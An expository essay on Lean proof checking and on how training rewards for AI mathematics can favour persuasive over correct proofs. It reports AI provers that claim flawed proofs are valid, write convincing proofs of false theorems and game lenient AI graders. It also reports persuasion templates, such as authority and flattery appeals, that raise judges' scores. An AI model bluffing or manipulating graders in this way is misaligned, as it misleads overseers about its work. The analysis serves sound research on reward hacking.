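# Formal proof verification and the incentive to persuade in AI mathematics

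## What a proof assistant checks and what a training reward measures

A proof assistant is a program in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, so that the program can check every step. Isabelle and Rocq are two of the older ones, but AI research on mathematics now mostly uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. AI systems now write proofs in Lean and in ordinary mathematical English, and developers train them to do both.

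A person or another AI model has to read and grade each of the English proofs. Training that rewards high grades will reward whatever produces them, including correct arguments but sometimes also a confident tone or a polished layout. From here on, "persuasion" means raising a judge's confidence or rating through features that aren't evidence for what is being judged. Writing "clearly" over a gap in a proof is persuasion, but filling the gap isn't, because the filled gap is evidence that the proof works. Lean checks a proof without evaluating any prose, so training on Lean's results seems like a way to stop rewarding persuasion. Whether it does depends on exactly what Lean checks and what the training rewards.

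### How Lean works

In his May talk *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, De Moura (2026) gives an example short enough to read in full. All of it is his except the boastful first line.

```lean
-- A striking new bound on large numbers.
def large : Nat := 38

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
```

The two dashes open a comment for human readers. The second line defines `large` as the natural number 38. The last line contains a theorem named `large_lt`, which asserts that `37 < large`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` introduces tactics, which are small programs that build a proof piece by piece. This proof uses one tactic, `decide`, which computes whether 37 is less than 38 and, if so, constructs a proof.

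The formal statement is the theorem as written in Lean, including every definition it depends on. In this example, it consists of `37 < large` and the line that sets `large` to 38. If that line set `large` to 37 instead, the theorem would be false, even though the line stating it would be the same.

A tactic constructs a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 38 is an object of type `Nat`. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" (`P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`). Its proof term is `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks whether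 the term has the type given by the statement, and its yes-or-no result is the kernel verdict.

This division of labour is why the tactics need no trust. A tactic can be enormous, buggy or the output of a neural network, and if it builds a bad term the kernel rejects the term. Users can also export a proof and run it through a checker that somebody else wrote. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, built one that can recheck all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original kernel. (Bugs in the checkers, and malicious code around them, remain possible.)

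Every proof in Lean ultimately rests on axioms. Three are standard: one treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one governs the construction of quotients. An author can declare others, and the kernel will then accept whatever follows from them, sensible or not. Lean also uses an axiom to handle unfinished proofs. A writer can put the word `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean records the gap as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The kernel's acceptance of a theorem is therefore worth little unless someone checks which axioms it depends on. The command `#print axioms` lists them, and Lean's reference manual advises users to check that only the three standard ones appear.

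In the example, the kernel checks that the term proves `37 < 38`. It never receives the comment, and it treats the names only as labels, so renaming `large` to `n` throughout would not change the result. Nor would a journal article or a press release about `large_lt`. For the definition, the kernel confirms only that 38 is a natural number, because Lean's logic doesn't cover whether 38 deserves to be called large. The reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and leaves the second question to people. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, makes a similar point about journals in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, while Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 without assessing whether that is interesting.

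The example needs only what ships with Lean. Serious mathematics also needs groups, manifolds, integrals and so on, which people get from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* counts 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions (many generated by software) and 770 contributors. Sixty people review contributions, and 28 of them are maintainers, who can accept them. Reviewers who understand the mathematics can check that a definition captures the intended concept, which the kernel can't do. If a contributor defines "continuous function" in a way that includes some discontinuous ones, the kernel will accept the definition as long as it is well formed, and will then accept correct proofs of theorems about the wrong functions.

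Mathematicians disagree about how much of research mathematics this human review already covers. De Moura's slides estimate that Mathlib is fewer than 1,000 definitions short of full coverage. In a February 2026 discussion of the same estimate, *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, Commelin (2026) wrote that he would have guessed at least ten times as many, but stressed that he hadn't researched it. On either figure, a new result can easily depend on definitions that no Mathlib reviewer has seen.

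### Two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A language model receives a prompt, say a theorem to prove, and samples an answer. Some procedure gives the answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Many current systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group:

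Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how strongly the algorithm makes the model more or less likely to give that answer. If one proof out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If a grader gives two proofs 1 and 0.5, their advantages are +1 and −1, whatever the grader's reason for preferring the first.

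The behavior that training reinforces therefore depends on where r comes from. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) compares two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a deterministic checker, such as a unit test, an answer key or a theorem prover, replaces the reward model. For mathematics, the relevant distinction is slightly narrower. A verdict-based reward depends only on the kernel verdict for a statement fixed in advance, while an approval-based reward depends on how a human or AI judge rates the output.

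In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) define the simplest form of verdict-based reward as g(Y) = 1 if the proof Y passes Lean, and 0 otherwise. Two proofs that pass earn the same reward, however readable they are. Kim and Yun also give a failed proof partial credit for the tactics before its first error, but Lean's output determines that credit too, with no reader's judgment involved.

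AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, is the best-known system of this type. A network with 3 billion parameters receives the current state of a proof, meaning what is known and what remains to be shown, and proposes tactics that a search procedure tries in Lean. An attempt ends when Lean has verified a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic carries a reward of −1, so a proof whose longest branch takes twelve tactics scores −12, and the network learns to favor shorter proofs. The reward therefore depends on length as well as Lean's verdict, and both are determined by machine. The network trains on successful proofs and disproofs but not on failed attempts, and human-written proofs from Mathlib make up 10% of the training data. A final check runs each finished proof through the standard Lean program and confirms that it uses only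 the three standard axioms.

AlphaProof also does not choose what it proves. A separate language model translated about 1 million problems from English into some 80 million formal statements, making several attempts per problem. A scheduler assigns these statements to AlphaProof, choosing at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. Many of the translations are wrong. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator got 60% right on the first try. Hubert and colleagues point out that this does no harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still something to prove or refute. The scheduler ranks problems by "interestingness", which is high if a problem is new to the system or if AlphaProof solves it on some attempts and fails on others. Outside training, the accuracy of the translation matters a great deal. For the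 2024 IMO, human experts wrote the formal statements, and AlphaProof solved three of the five problems it attempted.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a quite different approach, which trains on written proofs. The team started from 17,503 competition problems, had a model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those scores, then used its score as the main part of the reward for a third model, the generator, which writes the proofs. In later rounds, they labelled new proofs from many runs of the verifier, and in the last two rounds these automatic labels replaced the human ones. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

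This reward includes exposition by design. The generator's prompt calls for a solution that is "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", and a correct proof that skips details may score only 0.5. That is reasonable, since a reader can't check a missing step. But the reward then uses one number to measure both the argument itself and how it comes across.

Shao and colleagues clearly worried about bluffing, and they built in a counterweight. The generator must grade its own proof, and its total reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score plus up to 0.24 for an accurate self-assessment. It's worth working through what this pays for a proof with a fatal flaw:

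| | Generator claims full marks | Generator admits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier finds the flaw (score 0) | 0 | up to 0.24 |
| Verifier misses the flaw (score 1) | up to 1 | 0.76 |

Honesty increases the reward in the top row but reduces it by 0.24 in the bottom row. This is because "accurate" can only mean "in agreement with the verifier", so the safeguard is only as good as the verifier.

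Evidently, the verifier was good enough for many purposes, and the generator had not mainly learned to produce proofs that only looked convincing. Human experts marked the finished system's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and earned 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates.

More recently, *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on Olympiad problems without Lean or human graders. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, with a scale from 0 to 7, typical errors that earn nothing and specific deductions. A much smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, then applied the schemes to every attempt during training. Qu and colleagues chose it because it graded nearly as well as a model six times its size, and faster. A detailed marking scheme ties the grade to particular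 mathematical steps, which presumably leaves less room for style to affect the grade. But a judge must still decide whether a given paragraph contains the step, and *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that model judges can give credit to authoritative-looking proofs with fatal flaws.

### Five parts of a mathematical output

AlphaProof and DeepSeekMath-V2 had to do only part of what a mathematician does when publishing a result. Other people chose the problems, and nobody asked either system to argue that its theorems were new or important. An AI system that does research has to produce more, and it helps to consider each part of its output separately. De Moura's two lines and the comment above them already contain nearly all of those parts.

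| Part of the output | In the example | What the kernel does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | `37 < large` | Checks that it is well formed, then takes it as the thing to prove |
| Definitions | `large` is 38 | Checks that they are well formed |
| Proof | the term that `decide` builds | Accepts or rejects it |
| Exposition | "bound on large numbers" | Nothing |
| Significance claims | "striking", "new" | Nothing |

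Definitions are strictly part of the formal statement, but they have their own row because a reader can study the theorem line carefully without ever opening them, and in a research project they may run to thousands of lines. Exposition is the prose that explains the result and its proof. It normally includes an informal claim, which states in English what has been proved. A formal statement is faithful if it matches that claim. The one in the example is not faithful, or not very, because "a bound on large numbers" suggests a theorem about many numbers and the code concerns one. Significance claims are assertions that a result is new, difficult or important, or that a machine found it without human help. Theorem choice underlies all five parts. It is the decision to prove this statement rather than any of the endless others that Lean would also accept.

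AlphaProof was rewarded only for its proofs. Its developers and their translation model supplied the statements, Lean and Mathlib supplied nearly all the definitions, and there was no prose. Hubert and colleagues expect research mathematics to be harder partly because it requires new concepts as well as new proofs, and they describe mathematical taste in AI as an open question. Once a system picks its own theorems, writes its own definitions and explains its own results, someone has to judge how well it did each, and the kernel's verdict covers only one row of the table. In which of the other rows can a system still earn a reward by persuading the judge?

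## Persuasion and the judging of written proofs

No kernel checks any part of a proof written in English, and a single grade often covers the argument, the exposition and any claims about the result. Persuasion can therefore influence the grade more here than anywhere else in AI mathematics, and this is also where researchers have studied it most directly.

### Correct, convincing, illuminating, persuasive

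A proof is correct if its steps establish the statement, whether or not anyone believes them, and convincing if it makes a reader confident that the statement is true. A proof can have either property without the other. For example, a great many people had confidence in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which didn't work. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that Wiles presented it in a 1993 lecture series, and newspapers around the world announced that he had solved the 350-year-old problem. A peer reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair.

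An argument can also be convincing without being a proof. The mathematician Tim Gowers has given an informal argument that one million sevens appear in the decimal expansion of π. The argument makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

Understanding a proof means seeing why the statement holds, which is different from being confident that it does. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science about papers with 20 authors in which each author understands only their own part. Presumably all 20 are still confident in the result.

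Specialists often use the word "persuasion" neutrally. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, define being persuaded as using an argument to gain confidence in its conclusion, so a flawless proof persuades its readers. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) similarly treats rhetoric as a normal part of mathematics, which has always had a social side. In a narrower sense, persuasion is only the effect of features that aren't evidence. Wiles's 1993 lectures were convincing and incorrect but not persuasive in this narrower sense, because most of what impressed his audience was presumably real mathematics.

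### What counts as evidence

The narrow definition depends on which features of a proof are evidence that it is correct. A feature is evidence if it turns up more often in correct proofs than in flawed ones, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds of correctness after seeing the feature = odds before × P(feature | correct) / P(feature | flawed)

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Hypothetically, if 80% of correct proofs by human authors read well and only 20% of flawed ones do, good writing multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by four. A reader who starts at 50% confidence should then move to 80%. If an AI system writes everything well, good writing doesn't change the odds, and the reader should stay at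 50%. A reader who still makes the inference that was sound for human authors will move to 80% anyway, and that extra confidence comes from persuasion.

A clear layout can justify more confidence in a proof even if every author uses one. Numbered lemmas make errors easier to find, so a careful reader who finds none has stronger evidence that the proof is correct than if it were disorganized. This only works if the reader checks the proof. One way to test whether a layout helps judges find errors or just persuades them is to use it for a flawed proof. The grade should go down if the layout helps them find the flaw, but if it goes up instead, the layout is persuading them.

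An author who writes "clearly" in a proof is claiming that the reader could easily fill in the step. Experts do this routinely, and other experts accept it. In *QEDBENCH*, which compares expert and AI marks for university-level proofs, the experts often let standard steps in complex analysis pass where some AI judges deducted marks. The word saves time for readers who can supply the step, but for those who can't, it only replaces a check. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, a proof that fails to explain a minor fact gets 0.9, and one with a small logical error gets 0.75. A judge has to work out the step to choose between those marks, and the word "clearly" discourages judges from doing so.

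An author's reputation is the most awkward case. A good track record is evidence that a theorem is true, and perhaps that any gaps in the proof are fixable. It is much weaker evidence that the argument on the page is complete, which is normally what a grader has to decide. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos similarly distinguish deferring to an expert about a statement from deferring about whether an argument justifies it. Deference can be reasonable. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) quotes a participant in Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's research who assumed that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence against his own claim. An AI system in training has no such record to distinguish one of its attempts from another, but it can easily write that an expert has checked the proof.

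### Human readers

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos ran three experiments to find out whether reputation influences mathematicians. In the first, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments online and rated how much each one persuaded them, from 0 to 100%. The arguments were Gowers's argument about π, a picture that J. E. Littlewood used to support a fixed-point theorem, and a textbook proof by induction about the size of the nth prime. For each argument, only a random selection of participants saw where it came from.

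Gowers's name raised the average rating of his argument by 8 percentage points. Littlewood's name raised the researchers' rating of the picture by 17 points but had no significant effect on the students' rating. Many of the students commented that a picture is not a proof. Naming the textbook made no difference to the rating of the induction proof, which was around 80% either way.

A textbook may not carry much authority, so the second experiment, with 71 mathematicians at US universities, replaced the induction proof with a harder one by the celebrated mathematician George Pólya. His name made no difference either, while Gowers's and Littlewood's names again raised the ratings. In the third experiment, 214 mathematicians were told to judge each claim using only the information in the argument, but Gowers's and Littlewood's names still raised the ratings.

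Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that an author's name influences readers only when they are still uncertain after reading the argument. This is reassuring for proofs that a reader can check completely, but less so for long and difficult ones, and they acknowledge that a much more complex proof might have shown an effect. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which one mathematician said "must be right", partly because Perelman's earlier work had been reliable.

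The pattern held in three separate samples of mathematicians, but the sizes of these effects deserve less weight because the ratings were very noisy. One researcher gave the anonymous version of Gowers's argument 0% and another gave it 100%. In a related paper, *How persuaded are you?*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008) identified at least five ways of interpreting a question about how persuasive an argument is.

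Presentation matters as well as authorship. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos found in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* that mathematicians and students rated a visual argument as significantly more persuasive when text described the image. The text may have helped readers follow the picture, or it may just have made the picture look more like a proof. Weber, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident on the basis of authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by proofs they have read.

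Professional refereeing doesn't remove these influences. Mathematics journals usually send a paper to a single referee, who may well not check every line. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, points out that anyone can in principle replicate a mathematical paper just by reading it, and yet mathematicians know that the published literature contains many mistakes. Reading a proof is hard work. (At top journals, a paper may not even get that far, since Greiffenhagen (2023) describes editors asking senior experts for quick opinions on a paper's importance before anyone checks it.)

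Mathematicians compensate for this over time. According to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, publication is often only the first step, and a result gains acceptance if it holds up over time and other mathematicians use it. An AI prover in training normally gets its reward soon after one grading, and nobody takes the reward back if the proof later turns out to be wrong.

### AI judges

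In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges directly by adding persuasive language to incorrect solutions and measuring whether the scores went up.

The problems came from six benchmarks (MATH, MathQA, MMLU, AMC, GSM8k and SVAMP) and ranged from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. Hwang and colleagues took up to 100 questions from each, or 40 from AMC. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a solution containing a deliberate error, and human reviewers confirmed that the reasoning was coherent enough to follow. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions for correctness from 0 to 5, with and without the persuasive language. The judges included Llama and Qwen models of various sizes, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

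Hwang and colleagues used seven persuasion techniques, each with five templates. The table covers four of the judges on all six benchmarks, or 24 cases per technique. The last column averages the score changes they report for those cases, including decreases.

| Technique | What the added text conveys | Cases where the score rose | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved of this kind of reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
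| Reciprocity | The author made an effort, and the score should reflect it | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A judge that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | A mathematics expert has validated the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to recognise the reasoning | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | About 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The author worked hard in difficult circumstances | 7 | −1.0% |

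These effects are small, and even the Consistency appeal adds only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The abstract's "up to 8%" comes from a single combination, in which that appeal raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on the 40 AMC problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues' averages for each technique are slightly higher than those in the table because they leave out the cases where persuasion failed.

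GPT-4o was much harder to persuade. The scores it gave rose in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and fell in the other 28. An appeal to majority opinion lowered its scores on every benchmark, which might mean that it treated the appeal as suspicious. But reciprocity raised its scores on five of the six benchmarks.

In follow-up tests, Hwang and colleagues tried pairs of persuasion techniques on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. The strongest pair raised its scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because its reasoning often included the persuasive language. When the same judge had to choose between two solutions, adding a Consistency appeal to one raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, with most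 of the increase coming from fewer ties.

On its own, this is limited evidence about today's AI judges of proofs. The judges are old, most of the problems are elementary, and Hwang and colleagues removed proof questions from MMLU. But people wrote the templates by hand, whereas a training run tries a huge number of variations and keeps whatever scores well. The judges were also strikingly generous before anyone tried to persuade them, giving these deliberately incorrect solutions average scores between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5. Some partial credit is fair, but for most of these judges, missing or forgiving errors looks like a bigger problem than flattery.

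*QEDBENCH* tests newer judges on harder material. Five AI models attempted 272 university-level problems, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and seven AI judges marked them as well. The experts gave a pass, meaning at least 0.9 out of 1, to 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Of the proofs that the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. (Some of those proofs had only one small error, since a score of 0.75 counts as a fail.)

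This leniency could come from missed mistakes rather than persuasion, but there is some evidence that appearance plays a part. For Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max, scoring correlated with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The correlations were only about 0.16 and 0.17, which would account for less than 3% of the variation, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such relationship.

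However, GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave credit when there was no proof. Sometimes a prover timed out, and its output was just the problem statement followed by an error message. The experts gave these outputs zero, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case with the explanation that the credit was for including the problem and formatting it properly. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about the difficulty of a partition problem when the question was about minimum spanning trees (the ways to connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight). Its stated reason was that the proof was coherent, although not applicable to the question.

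These answers fit the definition of persuasion because features that weren't evidence of a correct proof raised their ratings. It's odd to say that GPT-5.2 Pro was convinced of anything, since it evidently identified what was wrong with them. But the prover receives only the rating in training, so whether the judge was convinced makes no difference to what the prover learns.

Several judges also rewarded proofs of false statements. One algebra problem mistakenly asked for a proof of a false statement, and some provers invented false facts to prove it, such as that every ideal in the ring of polynomials in two variables has a single generator. The experts gave these answers little or no credit, while nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9. In the spanning-tree question, half of the claimed equivalence was also false. When a prover gave a correct counterexample, DeepSeek-V3 scored the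 answer 0.75 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored it 0.9, both deducting marks because it hadn't proved the requested statement.

*QEDBENCH* cites BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, in which leading models confidently produced rigorous-looking proofs of false theorems. If a prover that does this trains on a false statement, and the grader resembles the judges above, the false proof will earn a high reward and an honest refutation may well earn less.

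### Whether training teaches persuasion

Some simple arithmetic shows how a lenient judge affects training. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's proofs for some problem are correct, and that the judge passes a fraction L of flawed proofs and wrongly fails a fraction H of correct ones. If every pass earns the same reward, then the share of rewards that go to flawed proofs is:

L(1 − p) / [L(1 − p) + (1 − H)p]

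*QEDBENCH* found that DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge, passed 39.6% of flawed proofs (L) and rejected 12.3% of correct ones (H). At these rates, if the model being trained gets a problem right 90% of the time, only about 5% of its rewards go to flawed proofs. That share is 31% if the model is right 50% of the time, and 80% if it is right 10% of the time. The real rates would vary from problem to problem, but the share rises as problems get harder for the model.

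Rewarding flawed proofs teaches a model to persuade only if the flawed proofs that pass share features it can reproduce. If a judge passed flawed proofs at random, the mistakes would add noise but wouldn't favor any particular way of writing. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem, all flawed, and the judge passes one because it looks rigorous. GRPO then reinforces that attempt exactly as strongly as if it had been the only correct proof. The features that win a pass can be very simple. *QEDBENCH* cites a 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues that a response could win an undeserved reward from an AI judge just by opening with a phrase like "Thought process:".

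There is direct evidence that AI judges give credit for features unrelated to correctness, and training reinforces whatever earns credit. A fairly natural inference is that training mathematical provers on graded proofs makes their flawed proofs more persuasive, but results from actual provers are mixed evidence for this at best.

Those results are mostly encouraging about correctness. Human experts confirmed that DeepSeekMath-V2, which trained against an AI verifier, solves very hard competition problems. QED-Nano, which trained against GPT-OSS-20B, scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench, two sets of Olympiad-style proof problems. It also scored 68% on IMO-AnswerBench, where only the final answer counts, so elegant prose shouldn't help. Qu and colleagues report that QED-Nano did far better than any other model with 4 billion parameters, including the one they started from. It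 seems to have learned a good deal of mathematics, whatever else it learned.

But QED-Nano reached only 57% on IMO-ProofBench, even when it could reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem, and scores like this don't measure whether training made the unsuccessful proofs harder to recognise.

Two details of the training give reason to ask whether the model learned to write persuasive proofs rather than correct ones. Before reinforcement learning, Qu and colleagues trained the model to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, partly to give it a good proof-writing style. They deliberately kept incorrect proofs, since these might still show the model how to write proofs. This is a reasonable way to teach form, but it also means that the model practised writing flawed proofs in the style of a much stronger prover. They then removed problems on which none of the model's attempts succeeded,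 as graded by GPT-OSS-20B. This filter would keep a problem that the model could never solve if GPT-OSS-20B sometimes accepted its incorrect proofs.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by collecting flawed proofs that a model wrote for the same problems before and after training, shuffling them, and asking experts with limited time to grade them. If the later proofs passed more often, the model would have become more persuasive. The worry would look much weaker if the pass rate stayed the same, at least for that model and grader.

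### Whether better graders would help

One could reply that these problems come from bad graders, and that graders are improving. Most of the judges that Hwang and colleagues and *QEDBENCH* tested were general-purpose models not trained specifically to mark proofs. Developers can train a specialist grader, as DeepSeek did, and keep training it on new proofs as the prover changes.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to judge proofs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the human label. On a separate set of recent competition proofs, the model's precision (the share of the proofs it accepted that were correct) rose from 23% to 54%, while it still accepted 95% of the correct proofs. That would be a large improvement for a prover training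 against this judge.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the judge on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each problem. A judge can't do well on this set by learning which problems are hard or which models are good. Here, training raised precision from 60% to only 63%, a change within the range of random variation, and the share of right answers that the judge accepted dropped from 67% to 17%. The judge had become far more reluctant to accept any solution, without getting noticeably better at telling right from wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it had mostly become better calibrated and better at spotting stylistic faults, such as missing justifications. They didn't test this separately, but it fits their finding that a stricter prompt, with no training, produced nearly the same numbers on both sets.

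Style can help predict whether a proof is labelled correct. On a popular set of human-labelled proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the mathematics. It labels a proof correct only if the proof contains three dashes in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". This rule got 65% of the labels right and beat GPT-4.1. It works because AI models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which produce more correct proofs than the others, often separate sections with dashes.

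The dashes are a small example of the signal Tao described. They are evidence of correctness only because stronger provers happen to use them, and they would stop being evidence as soon as a prover was trained against a grader that rewarded them. High accuracy on existing proofs therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader will stay accurate once a prover is trained against it.

More detailed marking instructions may help. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave their trained judge a marking scheme for each problem, its precision on the numerical problems rose to 99%, although it still accepted only 21% of the right answers. On proofs, the gain was modest, from 54% to 60%. However, when *QEDBENCH* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalized advanced shortcuts, the judge's agreement with human experts barely changed.

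Better graders would probably reduce the reward for persuasion, perhaps by a lot, but they would still judge proofs by reading them, so a prover could look for what impresses the graders. Tao prefers to make AI systems write their proofs in a formally verified language, which he told Live Science would "in principle" solve most of the problem.

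## The argument that machine checking removes the reward for persuasion

Graders of English proofs can end up rewarding persuasion because they read the prose. The argument for letting Lean do the checking instead has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the kernel verdict.
2. The kernel verdict doesn't depend on any prose.
3. The kernel accepts only valid proofs.
4. Someone other than the prover fixed the formal statement in advance.

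If all four conditions hold, the argument goes, persuasive prose does not increase the prover's reward. AlphaProof comes close to meeting them, since its reward depended only on the verdict and the proof's length, and it didn't write its own statements.

The conclusion about prose needs only the first two premises. If the reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict doesn't depend on prose, then prose can't affect the reward, even if the kernel is full of bugs. The other two premises are needed to ensure that the prover does the intended mathematics. With a faulty kernel, it could earn rewards for invalid proofs without persuading anyone. If it wrote its own formal statement, it could persuade people that it had proved something important by giving a trivial result an impressive name.

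### The argument in symbols

Let s be the formal statement, p a formal proof and e the exposition that accompanies it. The verdict V(s, p) is 1 if the kernel accepts p as a proof of s, and 0 otherwise. Then for any two expositions e₁ and e₂, the reward R satisfies:

R(p, e₁) = V(s, p) = R(p, e₂)

So training doesn't directly favor one exposition over another. GRPO, for example, reinforces an output only if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a model attaches four different expositions to the same valid proof, some modest and some boastful. All four outputs earn 1, so the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Leitian Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, treat this as a defect because the model learns nothing from a group with identical verdicts, but it is why machine checking appeals to people worried about persuasion.

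The order in which the model writes makes a small difference. If the exposition comes after the proof, it cannot affect the checker's verdict, so on average training does not push it in any direction. Prose that comes before the proof can influence it, because a language model generates each word from the words before it. If sketching a plan in English makes a valid proof more likely, training will reinforce planning well, but it will not reward a plan for merely sounding impressive.

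### Why the prose may still mislead

Even if all four premises are true, a prover can still write persuasively because of its earlier training. It usually starts as a general language model that has learned to write from human text and often from human ratings. If that training taught it to oversell, a reward that doesn't depend on prose won't correct it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example of a habit that survived in this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, rewarding only correct results and the right format. Its score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it still sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same reasoning, which they attribute to the two languages' large share of the base model's training data. Mixing languages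 is fairly harmless, but a habit of boasting could survive for the same reason. Their training objective also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which would tend to slow changes in habits that don't affect the reward.

A model's habits can also get worse when nothing rewards the worse behavior. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them difficult to evaluate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, saw a similar effect in programming when they trained a model to fix bugs and rewarded it only for passing tests. The model learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite explicit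 instructions not to.

Removing the pressure to persuade doesn't create pressure to be candid. Suppose a system proves a theorem that covers only a special case of a famous problem. It earns a reward of 1 whether its exposition says so or hints at a full solution. If it fails to find a proof, it earns 0 whether it admits this or bluffs.

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues report that models trained to get the right final answer often claim that incorrect proofs are valid, even when the flaws are obvious. When they asked their own proof generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it also tended to claim that the proof was correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws, so they added a reward for accurate self-assessment. Replacing their verifier with a kernel wouldn't have made the generator any more honest about its failures, because a reward based only on whether a proof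 passes gives no credit for admitting that it is flawed.

### Adding approval to the reward

The first premise, that the reward depends only on the kernel verdict, is unlikely to hold for a system that writes for people, because people will rate what it writes. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), developers adopted verifiable rewards to try to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making a task verifiable if at all possible. But open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't verifiable, so developers still also train on learned preferences.

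DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, is a well-documented example. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, the reward summed three terms: a rule-based score for reasoning, a score for general tasks that came mostly from reward models, and a bonus for sticking to one language. The first two terms applied to different prompts, so an appealing style couldn't make up for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. But the same network learned from both kinds of prompt.

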